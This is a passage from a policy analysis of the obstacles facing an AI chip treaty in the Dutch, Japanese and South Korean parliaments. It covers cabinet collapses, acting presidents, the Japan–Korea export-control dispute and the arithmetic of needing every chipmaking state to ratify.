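The treaty's content would therefore matter more than its label. A treaty limited to export controls and inspections, with national officials still issuing the licences, could plausibly pass as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. One with production caps or a foreign veto over sales would probably meet the kind of opposition that KORUS and CETA did, even if the government presented it as arms control.

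### How governments won

Governments offered compensation to people who expected to lose from the agreements, but this won over few opponents. One of Japan's legal amendments for the TPP made payments to beef and pig farmers permanent. South Korea promised its farmers more than 20 trillion won over ten years. The Democratic parties in both countries still opposed the agreements.

Dutch farmers received much less. In the motion by Amhaouch and Voordewind (2020), in *Motie van de leden Amhaouch en Voordewind*, the lower house asked the government to press the European Commission to monitor CETA's effects on farming, and to take supporting measures itself if the harm was disproportionate. Four of the five farm organisations that Melkvee names still opposed the agreement. But one of the motion's two sponsors was ChristenUnie's own spokesman, and concessions on farming helped his party justify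 its vote. Aid for ASML's suppliers might do the same for a hesitant coalition party. (The Ukraine agreement had no comparable group of losers, so the Dutch government needed to offer reassurance rather than money.)

Side declarations can rescue a treaty when opponents object to something the text does not require. The EU leaders' decision on Ukraine could rule out a promise of membership because the agreement never contained one. A similar declaration could assure Dutch MPs that an AI treaty does not cover machines for older chips, if the text leaves that open. It could not remove a veto that the text gives the United States and China.

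The changes to KORUS that satisfied American carmakers also made the agreement harder to defend in Seoul, so a concession to one parliament can lose votes in another. Lee's promise of later talks failed because it came only from him, and the opposition wanted one from Washington. For the same reason, a declaration on an AI treaty would probably need American and Chinese support to be convincing.

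Parties often changed sides when they entered or left government. The party that had negotiated KORUS fought it in opposition. Japan's Liberal Democrats campaigned in 2012 against joining the TPP talks if that meant giving up all tariffs, then took Japan into them months after winning office. A party whose minister signs a treaty may therefore vote against it three years later.

But entering or leaving office does not explain every reversal. Labour's senators came to support CETA while their party was still in opposition, and the Christian Democrats turned against the Ukraine agreement because of the referendum. Labour's example is encouraging for supporters of an AI treaty because it suggests that a change in the international situation can win over a party that has already voted no.

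The Dutch Senate could have rejected both EU agreements, so the government needed votes there that it did not control. For CETA, it waited more than two years to get them. Japan's upper house could not have stopped the TPP, though the case is a weak test of its influence because the government had a majority there too. South Korea has no upper house, but opponents still held up KORUS in a subcommittee for five months. A government counting votes for an AI treaty would have to include the Dutch Senate and South Korea's parliamentary committees.

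## What happens to treaties when governments fall?

A government that has secured enough votes for a treaty can still lose office before parliament votes. Between 2023 and 2025, two Dutch cabinets fell, Japan's ruling coalition lost its majority in both houses, and South Korea's president was removed after declaring martial law. No parliament is known to have refused a treaty because of these events. Their clearest effect was delay, which has been measured only in the Netherlands.

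### The upheavals of 2023 to 2025

| Date | State | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Netherlands | Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet fell over asylum policy |
| July 2024 | Netherlands | Dick Schoof's cabinet took office, with Geert Wilders's Freedom Party (PVV) as its largest party |
| October 2024 | Japan | The Liberal Democrats and their partner Komeito lost their lower-house majority |
| December 2024 | South Korea | President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law; the Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him 11 days later |
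| April 2025 | South Korea | The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office |
| June 2025 | Netherlands | Schoof's cabinet fell when the PVV left it |
| June 2025 | South Korea | Lee Jae-myung won an early presidential election |
| July 2025 | Japan | The Liberal Democrats and Komeito lost their upper-house majority |
| October 2025 | Japan | Komeito left the coalition, and Sanae Takaichi became prime minister with the support of Nippon Ishin |
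| October 2025 | Netherlands | The liberal party D66 narrowly won an early election |

In February 2026 Takaichi won a landslide in the lower house, and Rob Jetten of D66 formed a minority cabinet in The Hague.

### Who governs in December 2026

Japan's lower house and South Korea's National Assembly can each approve a treaty alone, and the governing parties won majorities in both. The Dutch cabinet has a majority in neither chamber of parliament.

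| Chamber | Governing parties | Largest other parties | Needed for a majority | Next election due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lower house | 66 of 150 (D66 26, VVD 22, CDA 18) | PRO 20, PVV 19 | 76 | By 2030 |
| Dutch Senate | 22 of 75 (VVD 9, D66 7, CDA 6) | PRO 14, BBB 11 | 38 | May 2027 |
| Japanese lower house | 352 of 465 (Liberal Democrats 316, Ishin 36) | Centrist Reform Alliance 49, Democratic Party for the People 28 | 233 | By February 2030 |
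| Japanese upper house | 120 of 248 (Liberal Democrats 101, Ishin 19) | Constitutional Democrats 38, Democratic Party for the People 22, Komeito 21 | 125 | Summer 2028, for half the seats |
| South Korean Assembly | 175 of 300 (Democratic Party and its allied list) | People Power Party 108 | 151 | April 2028 |

Most of the Dutch figures come from *Vernedering*, an article on the partisan site De Dagelijkse Standaard. The article is hostile to the coalition but cites the official counts. The Japanese and South Korean figures are the seats parties won at the last elections, in February 2026, July 2025 and April 2024. Defections and by-elections may have changed these figures slightly since.

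The Dutch cabinet nearly collapsed in November. Two coalition parties, D66 and the Christian Democrats (CDA), had agreed with the left-wing PRO and the small pro-European party Volt to raise wealth tax by €1 billion to fund an income tax cut. The third coalition party, the right-wing liberal VVD, said this broke the coalition agreement and voted against its own cabinet's tax plan, which passed with 76 votes. *Jetten cabinet survives crisis as coalition agrees to carry on* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the VVD's leader called the cabinet a "failed experiment" before four days of talks saved it. A new election would have been the fourth in five years (Cyprus Mail, *Dutch government faces collapse over wealth tax row*, 2026). Prime Minister Jetten has asked Sybrand Buma, a former CDA leader and now vice-president of the Council of State, to help find stable majorities (Associated Press,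 *Crisis talks keep Dutch minority government together after tax dispute*, 2026).

The tax plan still has to pass the Senate in December. After the lower-house vote, it was at least four votes short there, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingplan 2027 komt vier zetels tekort in Eerste Kamer* (2026). Jetten's difficulties could therefore return before the end of the year.

The Senate (Eerste Kamer) has also become more fragmented. It listed 15 party groups in April 2025 and now has 20. Senators who leave their party keep their seats, and the Senate's news record shows a series of departures, mostly from the farmers' party BBB. Two BBB senators joined D66, so the coalition parties have one more seat than in April 2025.

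An AI treaty would need at least 16 Senate votes from outside the coalition if every senator voted. PRO and Volt together have 16. Without PRO or the parties the VVD has ruled out, including the PVV, the cabinet would need BBB, the right-wing JA21, the Protestant SGP and the pensioners' party 50PLUS, which together also have 16. With either group, a single defection would defeat the treaty. If the two-thirds rule applied, the treaty would need 50 votes, one more than the coalition, PRO, Volt and BBB have together.

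These numbers will soon be out of date. Voters elect new provincial councils in March 2027, and the councillors elect a new Senate in May. BBB won only four of the 150 lower-house seats in October 2025, so it will probably lose many of its senators. If the government submitted an AI treaty early in 2027, the new Senate would probably vote on it.

### How the Dutch parliament shelves a treaty

A Dutch cabinet that resigns normally stays on as a caretaker government until its successor takes office. It keeps its legal powers, but parliament expects it to leave contentious decisions to the next cabinet. Either chamber can declare a matter "controversial" and postpone it until a new cabinet is in place. In the lower house, committees usually propose a list of such matters and the full chamber votes on it. A postponed treaty does not lapse, even after an election, so the next cabinet can continue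 with the same bill.

The treaty on the International Centre for Migration Policy Development (ICMPD) in Vienna shows how a cabinet's fall can delay approval. The Dutch government submitted the treaty for tacit approval, but members of the lower house demanded a bill. Their questions included whether the centre could make binding rules for Dutch migration policy. On 15 January 2021 Rutte's third cabinet resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Six days later the foreign affairs committee put the treaty on its list of controversial matters. Morijn and van Vugt report that approval eventually took 1,281 days, or about three and a half years.

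The cabinet's fall explains only part of that time. The next cabinet took office on 10 January 2022, so shelving the treaty for the whole caretaker period would account for only about 360 days. The other 920 days are still twice the average for earlier treaties of this kind. Morijn and van Vugt say only that the shelving played a part.

They also use the government's fall to explain why treaties moved from tacit to express approval took an average of 820 days after mid-2017, compared with 462 before. The later average covers three treaties and the earlier one covers seven, including one that the government withdrew, so the samples are too small to support a general estimate. Without the ICMPD treaty, the later average drops to 590 days across two treaties.

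The average approval time for all treaties does not show the same effect. It stayed at about 200 days in both periods, although caretaker cabinets governed for about 10 months of the first and 16 months of the second. But about three-quarters of those treaties passed tacitly, without a vote that anyone could postpone. The average is therefore a poor guide to the approval time of an AI treaty, which would need an act of parliament.

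While the ICMPD treaty was on hold, other treaties moved quickly under the same caretaker cabinet. In December 2020 the EU's governments agreed on the Own Resources Decision, which set new rules for financing the EU budget. Dutch law treats the decision as a treaty, and the government submitted it for express approval. The EU could not borrow for its pandemic recovery fund until all 27 member states had approved the decision. Both Dutch chambers approved it in time for it to enter into force on 1 June 2021, less than six months after its adoption.

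Parliament probably treated the two differently because delaying the budget decision would have held up money for the whole EU, while few people would notice a delay to the ICMPD treaty. An AI treaty that named the Netherlands as a required state would put parliament under similar pressure from abroad. But it would also be much more contentious than the ICMPD treaty, which would make it an obvious candidate for the controversial list. Its supporters could keep it off the list if they had a secure majority in both chambers.

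The Dutch parliament also kept dealing with treaties after the cabinet fell in 2023. In June 2024, days before Rutte's caretaker cabinet handed over to Schoof, the Netherlands gave notice that it would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. The withdrawal also needed parliament's approval.

A caretaker cabinet can still use the powers it already has. The Dutch economy minister intervened at Nexperia in September 2025, almost four months after Schoof's cabinet fell, and the government revised its list of controlled chipmaking machines that November, also as a caretaker. If an AI treaty were shelved in The Hague, ministers could probably keep refusing export licences under existing law, but they would have to wait for the legislation before admitting inspectors.

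Drafters should expect to deal with a caretaker cabinet in The Hague. Caretaker cabinets governed the Netherlands for almost half of the time between January 2021 and the start of December 2026. That period begins with a cabinet's fall, which makes the share somewhat higher, but the last cabinet to serve a full term took office in 2012.

### What an election costs in Japan

In Japan, pending treaties lapse when the prime minister dissolves the lower house. After each of the last two dissolutions, in October 2024 and January 2026, the Diet did not sit for about a month. The delay can be longer if a committee had nearly finished its work, because the new Diet starts from the beginning. But the government can resubmit the same text immediately, without the agreement of any other state.

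A country can change its prime minister without an election. Shigeru Ishiba announced his resignation on 7 September 2025, three days after Japan signed its investment memorandum with the United States. Takaichi replaced him in October and kept to the deal.

Japan's government also got treaties approved after losing its majority. After the October 2024 election, Ishiba's coalition held 215 of the 465 seats in the lower house, 18 short of a majority. In June 2025, the Diet approved a defence agreement with the Philippines that lets each country's troops train in the other. The coalition could not have passed it in the lower house unless some opposition members voted for it or abstained.

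Japan has similar agreements with Australia and the United Kingdom, which the Diet approved in 2023, when the coalition had comfortable majorities in both houses.

| Defence agreement with | Signed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2022 | August 2023 | 19 months |
| United Kingdom | January 2023 | October 2023 | 9 months |
| Philippines | July 2024 | September 2025 | 14 months |

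The minority government took longer than its predecessor had taken with the British agreement, but less time than its predecessor had taken with the Australian one. These times also depend on the other countries' procedures, so they don't show that losing the majority caused a delay. Most opposition parties support closer defence ties with Japan's partners, which probably helped. They might be less willing to accept limits on Tokyo Electron's sales.

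Takaichi's government is in a much stronger position than Ishiba's was. The Liberal Democrats alone hold more than the 310 lower-house seats needed to override the upper house on an ordinary bill when every member is present, so they can pass an AI treaty's inspection law even if Ishin leaves the coalition.

The opposition nonetheless wants the Diet to have more control over sensitive exports. In April 2026 the Centrist Reform Alliance, the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito demanded that the government notify the Diet before large arms exports, not afterwards as it planned, according to Jiji Press' *Opposition Calls for Prior Notification to Diet over Arms Exports* (2026). These parties would probably make similar demands about export licences under an AI treaty. The coalition is five votes short of a majority in the upper house, so it might accept some of these demands to avoid having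 to override that house.

### What an acting president in South Korea can do

A treaty before South Korea's National Assembly remains pending if the president falls, because the president cannot dissolve the Assembly and a presidential election does not interrupt its four-year term. It is less clear whether anyone can ratify the treaty while the presidency is vacant or the president is suspended.

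Under Article 71 of the Constitution, the prime minister then acts as president, followed by other ministers in an order set by law. The article places no limits on an acting president's powers, so its wording allows an acting president to sign and ratify treaties. Many Korean lawyers think that an acting president should only keep the state running and leave major new decisions to an elected successor. The Constitution does not say this, and no court is known to have applied the idea to a treaty.

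Three people exercised presidential powers between Yoon's impeachment and his successor's election, one of them twice:

- Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, until the Assembly impeached him too on 27 December 2024
- Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister, until March 2025
- Han again, after the Constitutional Court reinstated him, until he resigned in May to run for president
- Lee Ju-ho, the education minister, until Lee Jae-myung took office on 4 June

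In March 2025, while Choi was acting president, the Assembly consented to the UN agreement on protecting marine life in the high seas. South Korea deposited its ratification the same month, about 17 months after signing. A trade agreement with the Philippines, which the Assembly had already approved, entered into force on 31 December 2024, four days after Han's impeachment. An acting president can therefore ratify a treaty in practice, at least when the Assembly has approved it and nobody objects.

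A contested treaty would be riskier. In April 2025 Han nominated two judges to the Constitutional Court, and the court suspended the nominations because it was unclear whether an acting president had the power to make them. Opponents of an AI treaty could use the same argument against its ratification. Their case would be weaker, because the Assembly would have consented to the treaty, whereas it had no vote on Han's nominees. Even so, an acting president might prefer to wait for the election, which the Constitution requires within 60 days of a vacancy. The wait can be longer if the president is only suspended, as Yoon was for almost four months between his impeachment and removal.

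The crisis affected negotiations more than finished treaties. When South Korean ministers discussed tariffs with Washington in April 2025, the Democratic Party warned Han's government against concluding a deal before the election. The two sides aimed for an agreement in July, which left the decision to the next president. A vacancy during talks on an AI treaty could keep South Korea from accepting a final text, and the other governments would have to wait or finish without South Korea.

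Divided government is a separate problem, but it has not blocked every agreement. The opposition controlled South Korea's Assembly throughout Yoon's presidency, yet the Assembly consented to a new agreement on the cost of American troops on 28 November 2024, five days before he declared martial law. Lee's party won its Assembly majority in 2024, so he is unlikely to face an opposition majority before the election of April 2028. If South Korea signed an AI treaty in 2027, the government would have good reason to seek consent before then.

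## Could distrust between Japan and Korea delay both ratifications?

The governments of Japan and South Korea both have enough votes to approve an AI treaty, but each parliament would also consider how far it trusts the other country. In 2019, during a quarrel over wartime labour, Japan used licences under its export-control law to slow the supply of three chemicals to South Korean chip factories. An AI treaty would rely on the same kind of licence. Distrust could therefore lead both parliaments to demand extra assurances, which might take months to negotiate. It is less likely to block ratification, because the two countries joined the same trade agreement during that dispute.

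### From a court ruling to a trade dispute

In October and November 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during the Second World War, when Japan ruled Korea. Japan protested that the two countries had settled all such claims in 1965.

On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that, from 4 July, companies would need a separate licence for each contract to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide or photoresists to South Korea. Until then, one bulk licence had covered repeated shipments. METI said export control rests on "relations of trust", which it considered damaged, according to The Japan Times' *Japan Restricts Exports of Chip and Smartphone Materials to South Korea* (2019). It also claimed to have found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling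 of the chemicals.

On 2 August the Japanese Cabinet decided to remove South Korea from its list of preferred countries, which qualify for simpler licensing, effective 28 August (CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019)). Japan did not extend the individual licence requirement to other goods, but South Korean companies had reason to fear that it would. Haggard and Kim, writing for the Korea Economic Institute of America, cite Korean estimates that Japan's wider powers could have covered about half of South Korea's imports from Japan.

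South Korea removed Japan from its own preferred list and complained to the WTO. It also gave notice that it would end a 2016 pact on sharing military intelligence, which the United States valued as a link between its two allies. On 22 November, hours before the pact would have expired, Seoul suspended both the notice and the WTO case. Moon reports in *Met Japan's demands, explained 'faithfully and sufficiently'* that Seoul resumed the case in June 2020. The WTO never ruled on it.

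The dispute ended after South Korea changed its position on compensation. In March 2023 President Yoon's government announced that a Korean foundation would collect donations and pay the victims. It then halted the WTO case again, according to *Korea to halt WTO dispute settlement process on Japan's export curbs*. Yoon met the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, ten days later, and Japan eased the controls on the three chemicals that month. South Korea restored Japan to its preferred list in April, and Japan's Cabinet approved the same step for South Korea in June (METI (2023)). Japan's change took effect on 21 July, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023).

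METI attributed the reversal to improvements in South Korea's export controls and noted that Seoul would withdraw its WTO complaint. Japan may have had a real security concern, since hydrogen fluoride can be used to make chemical weapons. But the timing supports the South Korean view that Japan was retaliating. Japan imposed the controls eight months after the first ruling and eased them within weeks of the compensation plan.

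### Why three chemicals mattered so much

Chip factories coat silicon wafers with photoresist, a light-sensitive material on which lithography machines print the circuit pattern. They use hydrogen fluoride to etch away unwanted material and clean the wafers. Fluorinated polyimide is used mainly in phone screens, so it mattered more to Samsung than to SK hynix. A company that runs out of any one of these chemicals may have to stop a production line worth billions of dollars.

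The import shares in the table come from *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, by the economist Kim (2024). They cover whole customs categories, including ordinary grades that Japan did not restrict.

| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, January 2018 to June 2019 | July 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresists | 93.6% | 93.8%, leaving out Belgium |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 39.9% |
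| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 10.9% |

Japan restricted only some photoresists, chiefly those for EUV lithography. These made up less than 1 percent of their customs category by weight (Makioka and Zhang, 2024, *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*). But Samsung was just starting to make chips with EUV machines and had few other suppliers. SK hynix was not yet using EUV in mass production, so a shortage of hydrogen fluoride was a bigger threat to it.

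### What the controls did to trade and companies

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 83.7 percent in volume from June to July 2019 (The Japan Times (2019)). Makioka and Zhang compared these exports with Japan's sales of the same chemical to other countries and of similar products to South Korea. They estimate that the controls cut the value of exports to South Korea by 96.8 percent in the third quarter of 2019, and exports were still depressed in 2021. They found no clear effect on the other two chemicals, perhaps because their customs data cover mostly unrestricted goods.

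South Korean companies stockpiled photoresists, and imports from Japan rose by 92 percent in July. The value of imports from Belgium grew more than tenfold. However, Kim points out that Samsung's Belgian supplier belonged to the Japanese company JSR, so Samsung got around the controls but still depended on a Japanese company.

Researchers disagree about whether Japan restricted anything in practice. Kim writes that Japan never enforced a restriction, while Haggard and Kim (a different Kim) say it effectively blocked liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months. Japan never declared a ban, but a delayed licence can leave a factory without a chemical just as a refusal can.

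The damage to South Korean industry was nevertheless modest. In a September 2019 survey of 1,051 manufacturers, 77.8 percent expected no effect, although 60 percent of chipmakers expected disruption at their subcontractors. Haggard and Kim found no significant change in the chip sector's profitability from a year earlier.

Investors were more worried. The event study *Stock market reaction to supply chain disruptions* found significant negative excess returns for Samsung and its main South Korean suppliers when Japan's removal of South Korea from the preferred list took effect. Haggard and Kim report that shares in two Japanese hydrogen fluoride producers, Morita and Stella Chemifa, fell by about 20 and 16 percent in the weeks after the July announcement. Those figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market, and other causes may have contributed.

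South Korea raised its budget for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won in 2020. The South Korean company SoulBrain began producing very pure hydrogen fluoride, and the American company DuPont announced it would invest $28 million in making photoresists in South Korea. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that South Korean companies able to make the restricted materials expanded their production capacity and sales but not their research spending, and it found no evidence that subsidies increased research. The companies seem to have adapted mainly by producing more with technology they already had.

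Japan therefore lost customers and gave South Korea a reason to build up competitors. In another working paper, *When Export Controls Backfire*, Kim found that South Korea's imports from Japan fell even for goods that the announcement did not cover. These losses give Japan a good reason not to restrict exports again, but South Korea still needs Japanese photoresists.

### How the dispute could affect an AI treaty

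Japan's 2019 export control changes needed no vote in the Diet. South Korean legislators could reasonably fear that Japan would again delay exports of chemicals or machines and cite the AI treaty as the reason. Before consenting to the treaty, they might want a clause saying that governments may use its controls only to limit AI.

Such a clause might still leave a gap if the treaty regulated chipmaking machines but not chemicals, because Japan could then repeat its 2019 measures under its ordinary export controls. South Korean legislators would need a wider promise about supplies to treaty members, and Japan would want an exception for real security risks. The two governments would then have to agree on who decides whether a risk is real.

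Many Japanese legislators believe that South Korea's courts reopened a settlement that both parliaments had approved. They might worry that a future South Korean court or government would also reinterpret an AI treaty, for example by allowing SK hynix to exceed a memory cap.

Each parliament might also wait for the other to vote. If the treaty could not enter into force until both states ratified it, ratifying first would carry little legal risk. But the first government to ratify would have fought a difficult vote at home for a treaty that might never enter into force, and it would lose some of its power to demand assurances. Waiting would be more attractive if the treaty could enter into force without one of the two states, because South Korea, for example, could have to limit its memory production while Japan remained free to build new factories.

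Some evidence suggests that distrust harms bilateral agreements between the two countries more than wider ones. Public anger led South Korea to call off the signing of the intelligence pact in June 2012, less than an hour before the ceremony, and the two countries did not sign it until 2016. But both signed RCEP, the large Asian trade agreement, in November 2020, during the dispute over chemicals. Japan ratified it in June 2021 and South Korea that December. RCEP is an imperfect comparison because it lowers barriers to trade, whereas an AI treaty would add licences.

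### The 1965 treaty and its two official readings

The Japanese and South Korean parliaments have approved a far more contentious treaty before. The two countries signed a treaty restoring relations, along with several related agreements, on 22 June 1965, after nearly fourteen years of talks. Many South Koreans suspected that Japan would dominate their country again. Student protests in 1964 had led President Park Chung-hee to declare martial law in Seoul, and he sent troops against new protests in August 1965.

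The National Assembly approved the treaty that month by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, while the opposition stayed away. In Japan, the opposition objected to befriending only one half of a divided Korea (Oda, 1967, *The Normalization of Relations between Japan and the Republic of Korea*). The governing party forced the treaty through the lower house in November, and the upper house approved it in December. The governments exchanged their instruments of ratification in Seoul on 18 December, less than six months after signature.

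Ambiguous wording helped both governments win approval. The treaty describes the agreements by which Japan took control of Korea as "already null and void". South Korea's government said they had been void from the start and that Japanese rule had therefore been illegal. Official statements collected by Oda show that Japan's government told the Diet the annexation treaty had been valid until South Korea became independent in 1948.

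The related claims agreement gave South Korea $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans, and declared all claims "settled completely and finally". In 2018, however, South Korea's Supreme Court held that the agreement did not cover compensation for forced labour linked to illegal colonial rule, which revived the disagreement that the negotiators had avoided in 1965.

Negotiators of an AI treaty might also want to leave the grounds for refusing a licence vague, so that each government could give its parliament an acceptable interpretation. That could help the treaty pass both votes, but the disagreement would return much sooner than it did after 1965, because officials would have to apply the wording to every shipment.

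### Relations in December 2026

At their fourth meeting, in Manila on 17 November 2026, President Lee Jae-myung and Prime Minister Takaichi agreed that their countries are important partners in supply chains and energy security. Lee said relations were "looking brighter than ever" and that each public's opinion of the other country was perhaps at a record high (The Korea Times' *Lee, Takaichi address upcoming US-China-Russia talks* (2026)). He also called for progress on the difficult issues that could still hold relations back. The governments are planning another summit in Japan in January (The Korea Times' *Japan to host South Korean president in January* (2026)).

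The improvement in relations between Japan and Korea seems to have survived a change of government. As opposition leader in 2023, Lee called Yoon's compensation plan a humiliation, but as president he has kept working with Tokyo.

Both governments also worry about being left out of decisions that affect them. They met shortly before talks between the leaders of the United States, China and Russia, which some feared could become a "second Yalta", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, Japan stress 'strategic communication' as concerns mount over a 'Second Yalta'*. A treaty council of only the United States and China would give Tokyo and Seoul a reason to bargain together. But good relations between the two leaders may not last through a long ratification, and a new court ruling or a dispute over wartime history could revive the distrust.

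### Safeguards and their precedents

A supply guarantee would address South Korea's concern most directly. Japan could promise to license exports to factories that inspectors had approved, unless it could show a specific risk of misuse. Because the harm in 2019 came from delay, the guarantee should also set a deadline after which a licence counts as granted. There are precedents for promises about supply. Both countries belong to the International Energy Agency, whose underlying 1974 agreement commits members to share oil in a severe shortage. The Chemical Weapons Convention discourages unnecessary restrictions on chemical trade between its members, but its general wording did not prevent the dispute over hydrogen fluoride.

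**Notice periods** would give governments time to talk before supplies stopped. The intelligence pact required 90 days' notice, which gave the United States and both parties time to find a way to keep it, but the new licensing rule for chemicals took effect in three days. An AI treaty could require about 90 days' notice before a member tightened controls on another, except in emergencies.

Dispute settlement has a weaker record between Japan and South Korea. Their 1965 claims agreement provides for arbitration, but when Japan requested it in 2019, South Korea did not appoint an arbitrator. South Korea's WTO case produced no ruling in more than three years. An AI treaty should let an outside official appoint the panel if a government refuses to cooperate, as the WTO's director-general can. The panel would also need to decide within weeks, since chip factories cannot wait years for chemicals.

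Japan and South Korea would not have to fear going first if they deposited their ratifications on the same day, after both parliaments had approved the treaty. The two countries exchanged ratifications of their bilateral treaty this way in Seoul in 1965. States have also coordinated in joining multilateral treaties. The Netherlands, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and Luxembourg deposited their ratifications of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together on 2 May 1975, and the United States and China joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016.

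A joint deposit would not settle which parliament votes first, and the faster country would have to wait for the slower one. When they sign the treaty, Japan and South Korea could reduce that problem by agreeing on a target date for the deposit, so that both parliaments could plan their votes around it.

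## How do the obstacles add up when every chipmaking state must ratify?

The obstacles in each chipmaking state look manageable one at a time. But a treaty that names the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as required states has to overcome all of them before it can enter into force, so modest risks in each country can add up to a large one. (Taiwan probably could not ratify, though the treaty might also have to wait for inspections to begin there.)

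### The arithmetic of three ratifications

The figures here are illustrations rather than estimates, since no parliament has voted on a treaty like this. Suppose each of the three states has a 90 percent chance of ratifying, and that events in one don't affect the others. The chance that all three ratify is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If two states have a 95 percent chance and the third only 60 percent, the joint chance is about 54 percent.

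In the second case, the chance that all three states ratify depends mostly on the one least likely to do so. Raising that state's chance from 60 to 80 percent would raise the joint chance to 72 percent, while making the other two certain to ratify would raise it only to 60 percent.

Further conditions would lower the chance. If the treaty also had to wait for inspections to start in Taiwan, and that had an 80 percent chance of happening, the 73 percent would fall to 58. If it were a mixed agreement that all 27 EU members had to ratify, the chance of all 27 doing so would be only 76 percent, even if each had a 99 percent chance. These figures leave out the United States and China, which the treaty would surely need too.

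Delays accumulate because the treaty has to wait for the slowest state. Suppose each state takes 12 months on average and is just as likely to finish in the next month however long it has already taken (an exponential waiting time). If three states start together, the first finishes after 4 months on average, the second about 6 months later, and the last after another 12. The expected wait is 22 months, and the chance that at least one state has still not ratified after two years is 35 percent.

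Real ratification times vary less than this calculation assumes, because the procedures have a minimum length and many have deadlines. If every state took exactly 12 months, the total wait would be only 12 months. The calculation is most useful for a treaty that could stall in committee or when a cabinet falls, as some have in The Hague and Seoul.

### Would the parliaments decide independently?

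The three parliaments would probably not decide independently. If each state has a 90 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all three ratify is between 70 and 90 percent. It is 90 percent if any obstacle that stops one state also stops the other two, and 70 percent if no two states ever fail together, because their 10 percent risks then add up to 30 percent.

An agreement between the United States and China is the most likely common influence on the parliaments. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that both powers still support the treaty when the parliaments vote. If they do, each chipmaking state has a 98 percent chance of ratifying, and if they don't, 58 percent. Each state's overall chance is still 90 percent, but the chance that all three ratify rises from 73 to 79 percent. A serious AI accident could also move all three parliaments together, but it would probably help more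 by making each of them readier to approve the treaty than by linking their decisions.

Other links between the parliaments would reduce the chance that every state ratifies. A larger memory quota for South Korea might lose the treaty votes in Tokyo, just as the changes that satisfied American carmakers made KORUS harder to defend in Seoul. If each state began its procedure only after the previous one had ratified, the expected wait would grow from 22 to 36 months, leaving more time for a cabinet to fall.

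The wait for ratification might also never end. Haftel and Thompson (2011) point out in *Delayed Ratification* that leaders may sign a multilateral treaty without intending to ratify it if they expect others to do the same. They get credit for signing and avoid blame for keeping the treaty from entering into force.

### Which chambers would add an obstacle?

Counting chambers can exaggerate the difficulty of ratification, because a chamber adds no obstacle if its preferences fall within the range already covered by the other veto players. George Tsebelis called this the absorption rule.

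Suppose a scale runs from 0, the present situation with no treaty limit on AI chips, to 10, a very strict limit. Each player prefers the option closest to its own ideal. A lower house with an ideal of 3 would accept any treaty up to 6, because anything stricter is further from 3 than having no treaty is. A cabinet with an ideal of 8 would accept all of those treaties too. Adding a senate with an ideal of 5 would change nothing, since it would accept anything up to 10, but a senate with an ideal of 2 would accept nothing stricter than 4.

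Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007), in *Vetoing Co-operation*, argue that adding veto players never widens the range of acceptable agreements and usually narrows it. They also treat a vote on a law needed to carry out an agreement as a vote on the agreement, which for an AI treaty would include the vote on an inspection law.

The table applies the rule to the chambers as they stood in early December 2026. It assumes that members vote with their parties.

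| Chamber | Would it add an obstacle? |
|---|---|
| Japanese lower house | No, because the governing coalition holds 352 of 465 seats |
| Japanese upper house | No, because it cannot block a treaty, and the coalition has the two-thirds needed to override it on the inspection law |
| South Korean National Assembly | No, because the president's party and its allied list hold 175 of 300 seats |
| Dutch lower house | Yes, because the coalition holds only 66 of 150 seats |
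| Dutch Senate | Only a small one if the left-wing party PRO supports the treaty, otherwise a large one |
| Taiwanese legislature | Yes, if inspections need a statute, because the opposition holds the majority |

Japan and South Korea each have one effective veto player, the governing coalition or party. The Netherlands has at least four, because any of the three coalition parties could bring down the cabinet over the treaty and the coalition also needs opposition votes. If PRO provided those votes in the lower house, its senators would probably follow, leaving the cabinet only two votes short in the Senate. If the cabinet instead won its lower-house majority with right-wing parties, it would need a different set of senators, who might want different terms.

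The rule is harder to apply when a treaty raises several issues at once. PRO's senators might want as strict a limit as the cabinet does and still reject a council made up of the United States and China. The count will also change with the next elections.

### What studies of other treaties found

Researchers have used trade and investment treaties, which are numerous enough for statistical analysis, to test whether veto players matter. Mansfield and colleagues studied 194 countries from 1950 to 1999 and found that those with more veto players were much less likely to enter trade agreements, after allowing for political and economic differences.

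Mansfield and Milner (2010), in *Votes, Vetoes, and Preferential Trading Agreements*, extended the period to 2005. They recorded whether each country ratified a trade agreement with each other country in each year. Veto players again made an agreement less likely, and democracy made one more likely. Mansfield and Milner argue that a government facing many veto players must either change the agreement to suit them or buy their support. Changing the agreement is difficult because the foreign government often wants exactly the concessions that the veto players oppose.

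This is only indirect evidence about ratification. A pair of countries that never negotiated counts the same as a pair whose parliaments refused an agreement. Mansfield and Milner also could not find the ratification date in nearly 30 percent of cases, so they used the signature date instead. Their results suggest that states with many veto players conclude fewer agreements, but not that those states often sign agreements and then fail to ratify them.

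Haftel and Thompson estimated how various conditions changed a treaty's chance of entering into force as time passed after signature. They used 2,595 bilateral investment treaties, which protect each country's investors in the other, signed by 176 states between 1959 and 2007. They assumed that the country facing the greater obstacles determined the date of entry into force, as would also happen with a treaty that required particular states to ratify. The table gives their model's predictions.

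| Situation in the more constrained country | Treaties in force within five years |
|---|---|
| No parliamentary approval needed | Almost all |
| Simple majority needed in two chambers | About half |
| Fewer political checks on the government than average | About 50% |
| More political checks on the government than average | About 25% |

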